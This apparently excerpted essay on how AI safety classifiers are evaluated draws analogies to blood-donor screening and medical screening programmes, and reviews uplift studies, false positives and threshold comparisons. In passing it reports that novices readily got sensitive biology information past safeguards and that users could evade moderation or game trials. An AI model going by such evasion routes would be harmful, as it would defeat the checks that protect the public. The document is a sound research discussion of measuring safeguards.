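| Withhold the blood from patients | One reactive screening test |
| Bar the donor from giving again | One reactive screening test, for most infections |
| Notify the donor | An attempt to get the results of further testing first, and notice within eight weeks |
| Let the donor return | A method of requalification that the Food and Drug Administration accepts |

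There are exceptions, such as for people who store blood for their own operations. If a centre notifies a donor before the further results arrive, it must pass those on too. The donor also gets the reason for the decision and, where appropriate, information about medical care.

A made-up example shows why the rules treat withholding blood and telling donors their results as separate decisions. Suppose a centre tests a million donations, of which 100 are infected. The screening test catches all 100 and wrongly reacts to 1 in 1,000 of the others. The centre therefore withholds about 1,100 donations, of which about 1,000 were safe. It loses about 0.1% of its blood this way, which is a small loss for protecting patients.

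But if the centre told all 1,100 donors that they were infected, it would be wrong about ten in eleven of them. If a further test gives a false positive for 1% of the healthy donors in this group, about 110 people still test positive, and 91% of them are infected.

For an AI company, the answer corresponds to the blood and the user to the donor. One uncertain score can be enough to hold back a dangerous answer, but the company should confirm it with better evidence before telling the user or the police that the user is a threat, or recording that on the account. The user's earlier exchanges correspond to the donor's past donations. After a reactive HIV test, the regulations give the centre three days to review its records of those donations. It quarantines those recent enough to matter, and the further test normally determines whether it releases them.

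A donor loses nothing when a blood centre withholds their blood, but a user who is refused loses an answer they wanted, so a company needs somewhat better evidence to refuse than a blood centre needs to withhold. Barring a healthy person from donating also does them little harm, while someone who loses an account can lose their work, so a company shouldn't copy the rule that one unconfirmed result is enough to exclude someone.

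Like blood centres, AI providers should explain their decisions to the people they exclude and give them a way to return. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's systems have deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal is often through more AI, which may repeat the mistake. Before giving blood, donors also acknowledge that the centre will test it and that a bad result will go on their record, and they can ask questions or withdraw.

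### Accuracy and benefit

The UK National Screening Committee's criteria also require good randomised trials showing that a screening programme reduces deaths or illness. Its *What evidence supports the UK NSC to recommend screening* (2026) explains that the standard is higher than for many other kinds of care because most of the people tested will never develop the condition.

Canada began screening one-year-olds for neuroblastoma, a rare childhood cancer, in the 1990s, according to Cancer Research UK's *How are cancer screening programmes decided in the UK* (2025). The programme found more cases but didn't reduce deaths, and many children had treatment they didn't need. Canada, Japan, the United States and Germany withdrew their programmes. Galleri, the multi-cancer blood test, had a good positive predictive value but missed its main goal in the NHS-Galleri trial. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents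 Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) gives a confidence interval from 8% fewer late-stage diagnoses to 14% more.

AI companies judge their classifiers by red-teaming, benchmarks and refusal rates. These show how hard a classifier is to bypass and how often it interrupts people, but not whether fewer people are harmed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says it is often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harm.

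An evaluator who sees only the final refusals may even credit the wrong safeguard. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested add-on safeguards for AI biology assistants. Two of six combinations passed a preset test for stopping risky requests more often than harmless ones. In both, the difference came from refusals by Claude Opus or its provider before the add-on had seen the request. Those refusals were 55.3 percentage points more common for risky requests than for matched harmless ones. One add-on reduced the gap by 4.3 points and the other left it unchanged. Mahato doesn't claim that any of the safeguards reduced biological risk.

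### What an outcome study could look like

The nearest thing to a medical trial in AI safety is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group. The models had no safety classifiers switched on, so the trial did not measure how much classifiers would reduce any help the models gave.

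In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) left the safeguards on. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on computer-based biology tasks, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. These results are worrying for the safeguards of mid-2025, but the study had no group with the safeguards off, so it can't show how much the safeguards reduced the help novices got from AI.

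A small 2024 trial by Anthropic came closer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the trial as having three groups and 30 experts, and as using both the normal Claude 3 and a version without safety training. The trial found no significant uplift, so there was little for any safeguard to remove.

A better trial would have three groups attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. One group would use a current model with classifiers, another the same model without them, and the third only the internet. If 12% succeeded without classifiers and 6% with them, the trial would need about 350 people in each of those two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each of the two would then be more than twice the size of Hong and colleagues' whole study. Volunteers would also have to try as hard to get around the classifiers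 as a real attacker would.

Another approach is to compare cases just above and just below the threshold. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments that a classifier had scored for violence and incitement. Comments just above and just below a threshold are very similar, but Facebook deletes many more of those above it, so the comparison is almost like a randomised trial. After a deletion, the commenter broke fewer rules, and so did other people in discussions of up to 20 comments. Hiding a comment instead of deleting it had no clear effect.

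This is evidence about behaviour, but the study measured rule-breaking by whether Facebook later hid or deleted more comments. Users who learned to phrase threats in ways that the system missed would therefore have looked as if they had reformed. The method also measures effects only near the threshold, not for the most serious cases.

An AI company could compare users whose requests scored just above and just below its blocking threshold, and have experts label a sample of what each group did next. For fraud, it could also count complaints from victims. Biological attacks are far too rare for such a comparison. Suppose that without classifiers there would be one AI-assisted attack every ten years on average. Even if classifiers had no effect, there would be a 37% chance of no attack in ten years. The chance of no attack would fall to 5% only over 30 years.

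A randomised trial on real users would be slow, and it would deliberately leave some attackers unblocked, though their victims would never have agreed to take part. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that malicious users could exploit such an experiment, for instance by opening accounts until one was assigned to the unprotected group. A blocked attacker may also switch to another company's model, so a classifier can work perfectly without preventing the attack.

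Classifiers may be useful even without trials to prove it. The UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence review criteria* accept that trials may be unethical or impractical for some high-risk groups, but still call for them wherever they are feasible. American blood rules allow centres to stop some tests if epidemiological evidence shows they are no longer necessary. An AI company could similarly state in advance what evidence would lead it to relax a classifier.

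An AI developer could also run trials to measure the harm from its classifiers' false alarms, which are common enough to study quickly. It could randomly assign users flagged in a mild category to get either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, then compare how many finish their work and how many leave. If the weaker model can't give the harmful help, the trial adds no risk for people outside it.
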